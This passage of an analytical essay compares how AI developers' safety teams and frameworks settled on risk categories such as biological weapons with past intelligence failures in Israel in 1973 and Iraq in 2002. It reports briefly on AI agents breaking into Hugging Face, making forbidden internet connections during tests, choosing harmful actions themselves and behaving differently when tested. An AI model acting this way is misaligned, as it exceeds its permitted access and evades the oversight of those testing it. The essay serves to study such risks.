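The team had 11 people in December 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Ben's Bites. It had about 15 by the following September, according to *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025). They included a bioengineering expert, three physicists and a former Air Force captain who studied how well Claude does in hacking contests. Graham told Goldman that he most wanted "craftiness", whatever the person's field. A team like this can change subject more easily than a team of virologists,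 and it seems to have done so. Anthropic's blog used to list the team's areas as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. The company's *Frontier Red Team* page now lists cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. National security may well include biology, so the new wording doesn't show that the team stopped working on biology.

The evidence is stronger for the last link in the loop, from test results back to the category. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a test suggested that the model might help terrorists make biological weapons. The team could not tell whether the model was safe, and the company delayed the release by 10 days, according to a TIME investigation summarised by Hvylya. When Anthropic's small laboratory trial of 2024 found no uplift, the company co-sponsored a larger trial. When its planning trials found a lot of uplift, it strengthened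 its safeguards. Biology has therefore received further work whatever the tests found. The loop would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary scientific caution, because a small study with an unclear result is a good reason to run a bigger one.

The team's place in the company may matter as much as its members' training. It belongs to Anthropic's policy division and has explicit instructions to publicise its findings, whereas comparable teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are closer to technical research. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that this probably gives Anthropic leverage in Washington. Being in the policy division also gives the team a reason to favour dangers that officials already recognise, although no published evidence shows that it has chosen its tests on that basis.

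Anthropic also staffed a Societal Impacts team, which studies AI's broader effects on people. The team had nine members and no direct counterpart at the company's main competitors, according to an article in The Verge excerpted in beSpacific's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. In March 2026 Anthropic brought this team and two other research units together in a new Anthropic Institute and planned to hire more people for them, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The company doesn't publish how many people or how much money it assigns to each risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether biology's share of the work has grown or shrunk.

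### OpenAI's Preparedness team

In 2023 OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to test models in the four existing categories and to make the case for new ones. These tasks conflict, because specialists in four fields have more reason to improve their own tests than to look for a fifth field. The team also kept losing its leaders. Aleksander Mądry led it in December 2023, when he told a Senate forum that the team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). OpenAI reassigned him in mid-2024, and two senior executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over his duties. Weng later left the company and Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting, so by the end of 2025 the team had no permanent head, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

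OpenAI advertised the job that December at $555,000 a year plus equity. The new head would develop threat models, run tests and set thresholds. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, traces the mention of mental health, which news coverage often presented as part of the job, to a post by Altman on X. Altman then invited applications from people who wanted to help with cyber defence, the release of biological capabilities and the safety of self-improving systems. These are the three Tracked Categories in the 2025 framework, so Altman mentioned a new harm but still sought applicants to work on the existing categories.

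In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Six months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff elsewhere in the company. Dent (2026) was among those who relayed the report, in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI denied it, and a spokesperson told both ETV Bharat and TNW that the team still existed. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that the work was divided by subject. The disagreement is mostly over whether people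 organized this way are still a team.

On either account, OpenAI's staffing now follows its framework. In its statement, the company mentioned unnamed research leaders for the three Tracked Categories only. It left out long-range autonomy, which its agents had just shown at Hugging Face. Other staff may well work on it, since a short statement to reporters would not necessarily cover every team. According to TNW, the case for the new arrangement is that specialists who sit with the engineers can act on problems that a central team would only write up. But it is unclear who would now propose a category beyond the existing three.

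OpenAI's record also contains the best evidence against the loop. OpenAI tracked persuasion for 16 months and built tests for it. If tests and staff protect a category, persuasion should have survived, but OpenAI dropped it in April 2025, along with nuclear and radiological weapons and most of model autonomy. The loop might still explain why biology and cybersecurity stayed, if more specialists worked on them, but this is a guess because OpenAI has not published the team's size by category or its budget.

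### The government institutes

The British government began with machine-learning researchers. In June 2023 the department responsible for AI employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced models. Eleven weeks later its new Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its first progress report that its team had more than 50 years of such experience between them. Three of its seven advisory board members held senior national security posts, including director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Taskforce announced partnerships with ARC Evals (later METR) on autonomy, the security firm Trail of Bits on cybersecurity, the Collective Intelligence Project on social effects, and the Center for AI Safety. None of the four specialised in biology, although the Taskforce also planned to work with Christopher Mouton's group at RAND, which published its study of biological attacks four months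 later. These choices show that officials could imagine threats other than a novice with a chatbot.

The team became the AI Safety Institute, which hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had more than 30 technical researchers later that year, according to the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, BusinessCloud reported. In this case ministers chose the category first and staffing followed. The government also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", Computer Weekly reported. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed, telling Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed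 to treat bias and discrimination as a priority.

The American institute followed a similar path. The Commerce Department set it up after Biden's executive order and appointed Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC and a member of the British advisory board, as its head of AI safety. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it should examine. Neither government regularly publishes how many staff work on each risk, but the public record suggests that changes in political leadership shifted the institutes' priorities more than specialists defending their fields did.

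### Philanthropic money

Donors can also decide which specialists find work. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was paying for biosecurity research years before ChatGPT, and also became a large funder of work on AI risk. In December 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped to draft Biden's executive order. Critics argued that a small circle of donors was drawing officials' attention away from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and steering them towards rules that large AI companies could most easily afford. RAND replied that its staff had given technical advice because the White House asked for it. Open Philanthropy generally defends its grants by saying that it looks for problems that are important,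 tractable and neglected by other funders.

The critics are right that such money can influence which questions researchers study. The results give less support to the stronger claim that funders get the alarming answers they want. Neither RAND's experiment nor the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which Sentinel Bio helped fund, found significant uplift on its main measure. Open Philanthropy also supported ARC and Redwood Research, which study AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, so its money helped pay for alternatives to the novice threat model. Without a breakdown of all spending on AI tests by risk, nobody can say whether these donors increased the amount spent on biology.

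### Why frameworks look alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become alike even when this doesn't make them work better. They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organisation that doesn't know what to do can copy one that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next.

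Teams, funding and copying have all affected frontier safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments to publish such frameworks, with thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies have done so and that six that made the promise have not. The promise was voluntary and let companies choose which risks to cover, so it helps explain why the frameworks exist but not why they cover biology.

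European rules have been more specific. Two of the risks in the European code of practice, harmful manipulation and loss of control, are headings in OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its other framework, so outside pressure seems to have brought part of the subject back. METR (2025) has since published a document that other companies can adapt, with headings that follow the code. This will make frameworks more alike, though it may also make them broader.

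In footnotes to its April 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria for choosing risks. OpenAI cited those criteria when it dropped persuasion. Copying can therefore spread ways of excluding risks, as well as the risk categories it is usually blamed for spreading between companies.

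People have also carried ideas between organisations. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the British Taskforce recruited from Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Stelling and colleagues, who reviewed the frameworks, work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped the Emirati company G42 write its own. They disclose this in the review, where G42 came third of the twelve.

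### Copying or agreement

Anthropic has observed that every such framework mentions biological risk. The companies may have copied one another, or all twelve may have looked at the same danger and independently reached the same conclusion. A company that worked out its own list should be able to explain why it included each risk and left out others, which a company that copied its list may struggle to do.

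Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria. Nine of the companies monitor between two and four areas, usually some mix of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Most do not explain their choice, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for justifying what they left out. This fits copying better than independent analysis. But the reviewers read only the frameworks, and a company may have done analysis it did not publish. Their standard, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is also very demanding. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

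The lists also differ. Cohere, a Canadian developer, rejects radiological, nuclear and self-replication risks because it considers the research on them immature. Google DeepMind covers all four areas the reviewers looked for. Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios, which most of the others do not. Companies that were simply copying would have little reason to disagree on these points. There is also good evidence that concern about biology came before the frameworks, since OpenAI's testers and Anthropic's experts were both examining it before either company had one. The two groups were not entirely independent, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but that doesn't weaken the case for taking a pandemic seriously.

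Shared omissions reveal more about possible copying than the shared concern about biology does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, criticised both for dealing poorly with structural risks, which Shevlane and colleagues had set aside in 2023. Stelling and colleagues gave every company between 0 and 10 per cent for having a process to find new kinds of risk. OpenAI had promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns" in 2023, but in 2025 it promised only to review its categories periodically or when it learned something significant. Companies may all include biology because the danger is severe and obvious, but that doesn't explain why they lack a procedure for finding risks missing from their lists. Imitation is one possible reason. Another is that such a procedure is hard to design and commits a company to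 acting on whatever it finds.

### Too few testers in 2026

A company also needs people, time and computing power to test for a new danger, and all three were scarce by July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Outside researchers often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. Some larger tests needed so much computing power that they were too expensive to run.

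Some new tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, said he had been asked to build a harder cybersecurity test from serious flaws that were not yet public. He would have to buy these on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a modest set of 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

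A shortage of time or money can preserve an old set of tests even without anchoring or copying, as in Page's example of a budget that pays for only one large study. A team with three days and an existing biology test will probably run it, because writing a test for something else would take longer. The pressure to reuse old tests is weaker in cybersecurity, where models score so highly on many of them that testers have to replace them anyway.

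Outside testers also have limited power to insist on something new. They depend on companies that give them access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short deadlines and restricted access to this dependence. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders to examine models during training. Companies would have to give testers access earlier, when there is no finished product to evaluate and more to keep secret.

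## Inherited assumptions in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies had trouble with inherited threat models long before AI companies did. A new analyst inherits files, routines and a settled view of the enemy, much as a new member of a safety team inherits a list of risk categories. When such a view has proved badly wrong, governments have sometimes appointed commissions with access to classified records, so the public knows more about how these mistakes happened than about most decisions inside AI companies.

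### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed the surprise largely on what Israeli officers called "the conception". This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

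These two premises were linked, because as long as Egypt lacked the air power, analysts could rule out an Egyptian attack and therefore a Syrian one as well. A single mistake about Egypt was enough to leave both fronts exposed. Watching for growth in Egypt's air force, which seemed an easy way to test the conception, would warn analysts only of the kind of war they expected, and not of an Egyptian government willing to fight without the air power. The Commission concluded that the conception had in practice become obsolete.

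In the days before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria massed forces along the front lines in unprecedented numbers. Israeli analysts interpreted the Syrian buildup as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years. A junior intelligence officer in the Southern Command gave his superior written warnings on 1 and 3 October, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports from declassified testimony that superiors reprimanded an officer who predicted a Syrian attack. On 5 October the analysts began to have doubts, but in their summary they still called the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low".

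At about 4.30 the next morning the Director of Military Intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, told the army that war would begin at six in the evening. It began at two in the afternoon. The war killed 2,688 Israeli soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*.

The army was unready partly because Zeira had promised he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves. Planners relied on this and never worked out in detail how the regular forces would hold both fronts alone. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar weak point, since some of its safeguards during development apply only if the company forecasts a dangerous ability in time.

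Zeira had held his post for only a year and had inherited the conception. The Agranat Commission found that he adopted his predecessors' pattern of thought and strengthened it. Aryeh Shalev, who had run the research department since 1967, testified that he was flexible and reassessed the conception from time to time, but the Commission read his department's papers and found that his evaluations had never departed from it. Several AI companies promise to review their risk categories periodically. Shalev's case shows why outsiders need to see the reasoning behind such reviews as well as the results, because a review that always confirms the old view may be either careful and correct or a formality.

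The case meets most of the conditions for anchoring. Evidence was available, and the Commission thought the Chief of Staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of that week. The analysts had a reason for their view, since earlier exercises had looked similar and no war had followed, but it was a poor one by October, when the forces were larger than ever before.

The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* disputes this account. It argues that the Commission was wrong to focus on the conception, and accuses one of its members of a conflict of interest. The Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* describes the limits on the Commission's authority and its failure to address the ministerial responsibility of the prime minister and defence minister. An inquiry that is more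 lenient with ministers than with officers is likely to attribute more of the failure to the officers. The analysts did dismiss the warnings, but it is uncertain how much of the disaster this explains.

### Iraq in 2002

American intelligence agencies made the opposite error about Iraq, partly because they had earlier underestimated its nuclear programme. In November 1990 they estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been running a large one and had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. The presidential Silberman-Robb Commission (2005) found in *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq, that this humbling discovery influenced the agencies' assessments throughout the early 1990s and afterwards.

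In October 2002 the agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons, and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no evidence for the nuclear and biological claims and no substantial chemical stockpile. The Arms Control Association quotes the commission's conclusion that the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments".

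Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had hidden its programmes, so the commission did not fault analysts for suspecting that it still had weapons. It objected that this suspicion "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. Some CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

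It was reasonable to learn from 1991 that Iraq was good at hiding things, but some analysts took the lesson too far. Suppose an analyst thinks a country is 80 per cent likely to have a secret programme, and a search finds nothing. If the search would miss a real programme half the time, the probability should fall to

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67.

If the country hides things so well that a search would miss a real programme nine times in ten, the probability falls only to 0.78. Ten such independent searches, all empty, would still lower it to 0.58. Good concealment makes an empty search less informative, but it doesn't turn the search into evidence that the programme exists. Some American analysts nevertheless treated missing or contradictory evidence as a sign that Iraq was deceiving them. Between June 2000 and January 2003, one family of technical sensors produced more than 1,000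 reports on Iraqi weapons. None contained a definitive sign of activity, and analysts made little use of the reports.

Analysts also built new judgements on old ones without carrying the doubts forward, a habit the Silberman-Robb Commission calls "layering". They claimed that Iraq had made much of its chemical stockpile in the past year, based on satellite images of activity at ammunition depots. The images supported this claim only if the activity involved chemical weapons, and a later reassessment concluded that it did not. A hypothetical analyst might be 80 per cent sure that such activity involves chemical weapons and, if it does, 80 per cent sure that the weapons are new. The probability that the activity involves new chemical weapons is then only 64 per cent. With a third layer of the same strength, it falls to 51 per cent, but a reader who sees only the last step will think it is 80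 per cent.

Unjustified confidence about one kind of weapon also spread to judgments about another. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to think Iraq had few chemical weapons left. Then an informant codenamed Curveball made up a story about mobile factories for biological weapons, and the chemical analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

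US intelligence agencies more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but analysts didn't know how much it had increased. They saw more activity in the images and concluded that Iraq was doing more. AI companies could make the same mistake with their tests. A company that tests for biological risks more often than for any others will probably collect more worrying results about biology, regardless of which risk is greatest.

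The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. A report from the Carnegie Endowment puts more blame on officials, who routinely dropped the analysts' caveats in public and treated nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a single threat. That criticism concerns what officials said, so it can be true alongside the commission's finding about the analysts. But only the analysts' errors are good evidence of anchoring. The analysts had a workable alternative, since the State Department, the Department of Energy and the Air Force had all recorded dissents that were somewhat closer to the truth.

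A wrong conclusion does not by itself show that someone reasoned badly, as Friedman (2025) argues in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, citing the political scientist Robert Jervis's study of the Iraq failure. The commission largely agreed, and thought that better analysts would have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew, but not necessarily right.

### Technology and the people who use it

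In the late 1990s American analysts wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons, and by October 2002 they wrote that it had them. The commission's report, as quoted by 911plus, attributes the change mainly to Curveball but also to Iraq's dual-use facilities, which can serve civilian or military purposes. Such a facility shows that a government has some of the equipment for a weapon, but not that anyone has assembled a team able to make one.

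Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars of biological weapons, make the broader criticism that American assessments concentrate on the spread of technology and neglect the tacit and organisational knowledge that a weapons programme needs. People acquire much of this knowledge by working together, so it can disappear when a team breaks up. A programme must also keep different specialists cooperating, often under secrecy that makes it hard to ask outsiders for help. If this is right, a threat model based on who can get the technology will overestimate how many groups can make a weapon.

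The same criticism applies to the novice threat model of 2023, though here it concerns access to information rather than equipment. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested practical skill as well as information, could not show whether a group could organise itself over several years. The criticism can also become an assumption itself, since someone who has learned that most attackers fail for lack of tacit knowledge may be slow to notice if AI models become good at teaching it.

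### Why first impressions last

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, tried to explain why capable analysts hold on to outdated views. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for colleagues between 1978 and 1986, which draw on experiments in cognitive psychology.

According to Heuer, analysts need a mindset, a set of expectations about what matters and how things are connected, because they receive far more information than they could interpret from scratch. Mindsets form quickly and resist change, since people fit new information into what they already believe. Gradual change is especially easy to miss because each new report differs only slightly from the last, so no single report seems to justify a new view.

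Poor early information makes the problem worse. Heuer describes experiments in which people looked at a blurred picture as it slowly came into focus. Those who started with a blurrier version needed a sharper picture to recognise it than those who started with a clearer one. They had formed wrong guesses from the blur, which made the picture harder to recognise.

Impressions can also outlast the evidence for them, as Heuer explains in the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*. When people hear that something happened, they think of reasons for it. If they later learn that the report was false, those reasons still seem plausible, so they go on partly believing it.

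If the same effect applies to AI, people who formed their view of agents in early 2023, when GPT-4 failed ARC's tests of autonomy, would need stronger evidence of danger than people who first looked at agents two years later. Experiments with blurred pictures fall well short of establishing this, but a company could easily check it by asking new and long-serving staff to judge the same test results separately.

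### Two remedies

Agencies now teach their analysts structured techniques for questioning a mindset. The key assumptions check has four steps:

1. Write down the current conclusion in a sentence or two.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Ask why each premise must be true, and whether it could have been true once but not now.
4. Keep the premises on which the conclusion really depends, and write down what observation would show each one to be false.

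Heuer gives similar advice in his closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts who think they already know the answer should ask what would change their minds and then look for it. The CIA's nuclear analysts could have noticed a problem this way in 2002, because by their own account almost no evidence they were likely to receive would have changed their minds.

Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses is more elaborate. Analysts who use it go through eight steps:

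1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, including unpopular ones.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against them.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, and reconsider the list of hypotheses.
5. Compare the hypotheses by the evidence against them, and prefer the one with the least.
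6. Check whether the result depends on a few items that may be mistaken or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the favourite.
8. State what future observations would change the conclusion.

One example is the dispute over why Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies believed that it wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The other explanation was that the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

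| Evidence | Tubes for centrifuges | Tubes for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes could work in a centrifuge | Consistent | Consistent |
| Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets | Consistent, if this was a cover story | Consistent |
| The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets Iraq had declared in 1996 | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| American rocket specialists thought the tubes were too precisely made for rockets | Consistent | Inconsistent |

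The top two rows fit both hypotheses, so the analyst removes them. Much of the agencies' case had relied on the tubes being able to work in a centrifuge. Among the remaining rows, one counts against centrifuges and another against rockets, so the result depends on whether both are reliable. The specialists later told the commission that they had not known the manufacturing tolerances of comparable rockets. Without their opinion, nothing in the table counts against rockets, and investigators concluded after the war that the tubes were for rockets. Hindsight makes the table neater, but even in 2002 the method would have directed analysts to the opinion that most needed checking.

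### Experiments on competing hypotheses

The technique has done much worse in experiments than in examples like this one. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience, into two equal groups. One group used the technique after half a day of training in it, while the other worked without it.

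Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and had 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language the man spoke, with figures for how common each trait was in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36 per cent) chose it, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33 per cent). Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

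One reason for the poor result is that the technique has no step for base rates, here the tribes' shares of the population. The Conda made up 30 per cent of the population and the Acanda 5 per cent. Taken together, the evidence raised the probability that the man was Conda to 46 per cent and that he was Acanda to 8 per cent, or by factors of about 1.5 and 1.6. Someone who ignored the base rates would therefore think the two tribes about equally likely, although the man was almost six times as likely to be Conda. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones.

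A threat model can have the same gap. Mouton and colleagues pointed out that biological attacks have been rare. That rarity is a base rate, and it would be missing from a matrix of evidence about chatbots unless someone thought to add it.

The 25 trained analysts did some things better. Twenty-three identified all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the others, and 15 tested how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with 1. But only 5 followed the central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. The study therefore tests the technique as analysts use it, which may produce worse results than using it properly.

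The study is also small, and by a rough calculation its results are compatible with anything from a loss of 24 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of 29. The analysts received all four hypotheses in advance, so the experiment could not test the step that makes people list possibilities they had overlooked, which may be the most valuable one for threat models. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. This is a fair point about weighing evidence, but it does not apply to coming up with new hypotheses.

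Other experiments are also discouraging. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that the technique reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, only in people without professional experience of analysis. They tested only 24 people, and the professionals had shown less bias to begin with. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a fictional criminal case and found that the technique had no advantage over general information about biases. Both groups already preferred questions that could clear the suspect. The version that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to analysts did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived when a researcher tested it with a scenario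 adapted from the intelligence on Iraq.

Simple arithmetic worked better in the same experiment with the tribes. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then combined the answers of several analysts. Together, these steps cut the error by 61 per cent. An AI company could do the same with its staff's estimates if they put their judgements in numbers. This would improve their answers to existing questions, but would not help them find the questions nobody had asked.

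The key assumptions check deserves some of the same doubt, because Dhami and colleagues found little evidence that structured techniques in general are effective. Their review does include some indirect support from an earlier experiment, in which people dismissed conflicting evidence less often when they first imagined how they would respond if the evidence pointed the other way. The check is also quick, so it can be worth doing even if its benefit is small.

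### Five assumptions from 2023

Suppose a safety team had run the check in December 2023 on this conclusion: the main catastrophic danger from AI is that an untrained person will use a chatbot to make a biological weapon, so developers should test for this before release. The conclusion depends on at least five assumptions.

| Assumption | What would have overturned it | What had happened by late 2026 |
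|---|---|---|
| The attacker is a novice | Trained people gain at least as much as novices from the same unrestricted model | OpenAI's 2024 trial pointed this way, but the groups used different models |
| The tool only produces text | A model uses software to complete a long, harmful task by itself | Models completed simulated attacks on whole networks |
| Harm comes after release | An unreleased model enters an outside system without permission | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
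| A human decides to attack | An agent with a permitted task attacks a target that nobody chose | The same break-in |
| The harm is one event with mass casualties | Separate harms to many users add up to thousands of deaths or serious injuries | Families allege individual deaths, but nobody has established a total |

The early documents were mostly broader than this. The assumptions had more influence on which tests people ran and when safeguards applied, so a team would learn more by running the check on its testing schedule and release rules than on its published list of dangers.

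The third and fourth assumptions depend on each other, as the premises about Egypt and Syria did. If only a human can decide to attack, and the public cannot use a model before its release, then an unreleased model seems fairly safe. So when evidence showed that agents choose harmful actions themselves, companies should also have changed how they protected their tests.

A break-in at another company is conclusive, but if the team waits for one, the harm will already have happened. A better trigger would be any forbidden internet connection during a test, which OpenAI's staff found about six weeks before the break-in. This trigger would cause more false alarms, since many such connections will be harmless faults.

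The assumption that harm will come from a single event is the hardest to overturn by observation, because nothing that happens on one day could disprove it. A team would have to collect data on the users a model harms and estimate the total, and if nobody has the job of collecting that data, the assumption will persist even if it is false.

The original danger remains when an assumption is overturned. A novice may still become able to make a weapon, even if agents can also break out of a test. After missing a programme in 1990, American analysts became too ready to see one in 2002. AI companies could overcorrect in the same way after the break-ins of 2026, by moving their biologists' budgets to agent security or by treating every reassuring test as proof that a model is hiding its abilities. A model might do that, but a company should look for separate evidence, such as a change in behaviour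 when the model seems to know it is being tested.

### A pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. Harvard's Belfer Center published one in 2026 about a major terrorist attack carried out with AI. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* interviews the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the pre-mortem. He says he and his co-writers hoped to help prevent such an attack or, if one happens anyway, to help people respond well enough to prevent another.

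The paper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that exceeds the casualty or damage threshold in state AI laws such as California's. Casper expects it to involve biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. He thinks it will probably come from either a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model, which people can use only through its developer, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. He says that removing the safeguards from an open model costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that about 15,000 such modified models are available on Hugging Face. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about six months. He thinks the trends suggest credible risks within a year or two, if not already.

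The pre-mortem is more specific than most early threat models, and it no longer assumes that the attacker is a novice or that the AI is a text-only tool. Casper mentions, for example, that attackers might use swarms of agents against infrastructure. But the pre-mortem keeps the other three assumptions: a terrorist decides to attack, usually with a model that is already available, and the result is one large event. A definition that legislators wrote for one purpose now also limits the scenarios that researchers imagine.

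This is a reasonable choice for a single study, and Casper says that it covers only one of the more dramatic possibilities and that the recent break-ins did not prompt the project. Readers may still treat it as a general forecast. A pre-mortem reveals ways to reach the disaster it starts from, so an organisation that wants to find missing threat models needs to run several, each starting from a different disaster. One could begin with an agent that causes harm during a test, and another with a product that slowly harms many of its users.

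### Limits of the comparison

Intelligence analysts study people who are trying to deceive them. Two days before the 1973 war, at least 93 per cent of Egypt's officers did not know that it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. In Iraq, only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt work on his nuclear programme and destroy his stocks of chemical and biological weapons. By contrast, an AI developer can run its own model thousands of times, change one condition at a time and read the logs, so it has less excuse for misjudging the model's abilities than an analyst had for misjudging Iraq.

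This advantage has limits. A developer can measure how much a model helps a volunteer, but not how many people want to cause a pandemic, and those people have as much reason to hide as any government. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Outside testers and officials see only what a company shows them, so their position is closer to that of the analysts.

Commissions also study failures much more than successes. Suppose that analysts rely on an old assumption in 20 crises and it holds in 19 of them. Only the failure gets an inquiry, so anyone who reads only inquiries will think that old assumptions are nearly always dangerous. The Israeli analysts had stayed calm during earlier Egyptian exercises that ended without a war, and no commission studied those correct judgments.

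A fair assessment would need a record of all judgements, right and wrong. According to Friedman, national security rarely has one because important events are uncommon, officials seldom say exactly how uncertain they are, and many judgements are secret. AI companies could keep better records by collecting forecasts in percentages before each test, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial.

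CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that once events have removed the uncertainty, critics overestimate how well they would have done and underestimate how confusing the information was. The Silberman-Robb Commission called hindsight an "occupational hazard" of its own work. The choice of the five assumptions above has the same problem, because it is easy to pick assumptions after seeing which ones failed. A team could still have found warnings about most of them in print by the end of 2023, but it would have been harder to know that these warnings deserved more attention than the many others published that year.

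## How long revision took, why, and what the delay cost

Hindsight also makes it harder to measure how late a revision was, because someone has to decide when the contrary evidence arrived. In the table below, each count starts with the first public observation, result or workable alternative that conflicted with an early assumption, and ends with the first published change to the rule or test. "Open" means no such change had appeared by the last date shown. The last column applies the four-part test for anchoring: available evidence, a workable alternative, a delay, and no stated reason for the delay.

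| Case | Early assumption | First public contrary evidence | First formal revision | Months between | Four-part test |
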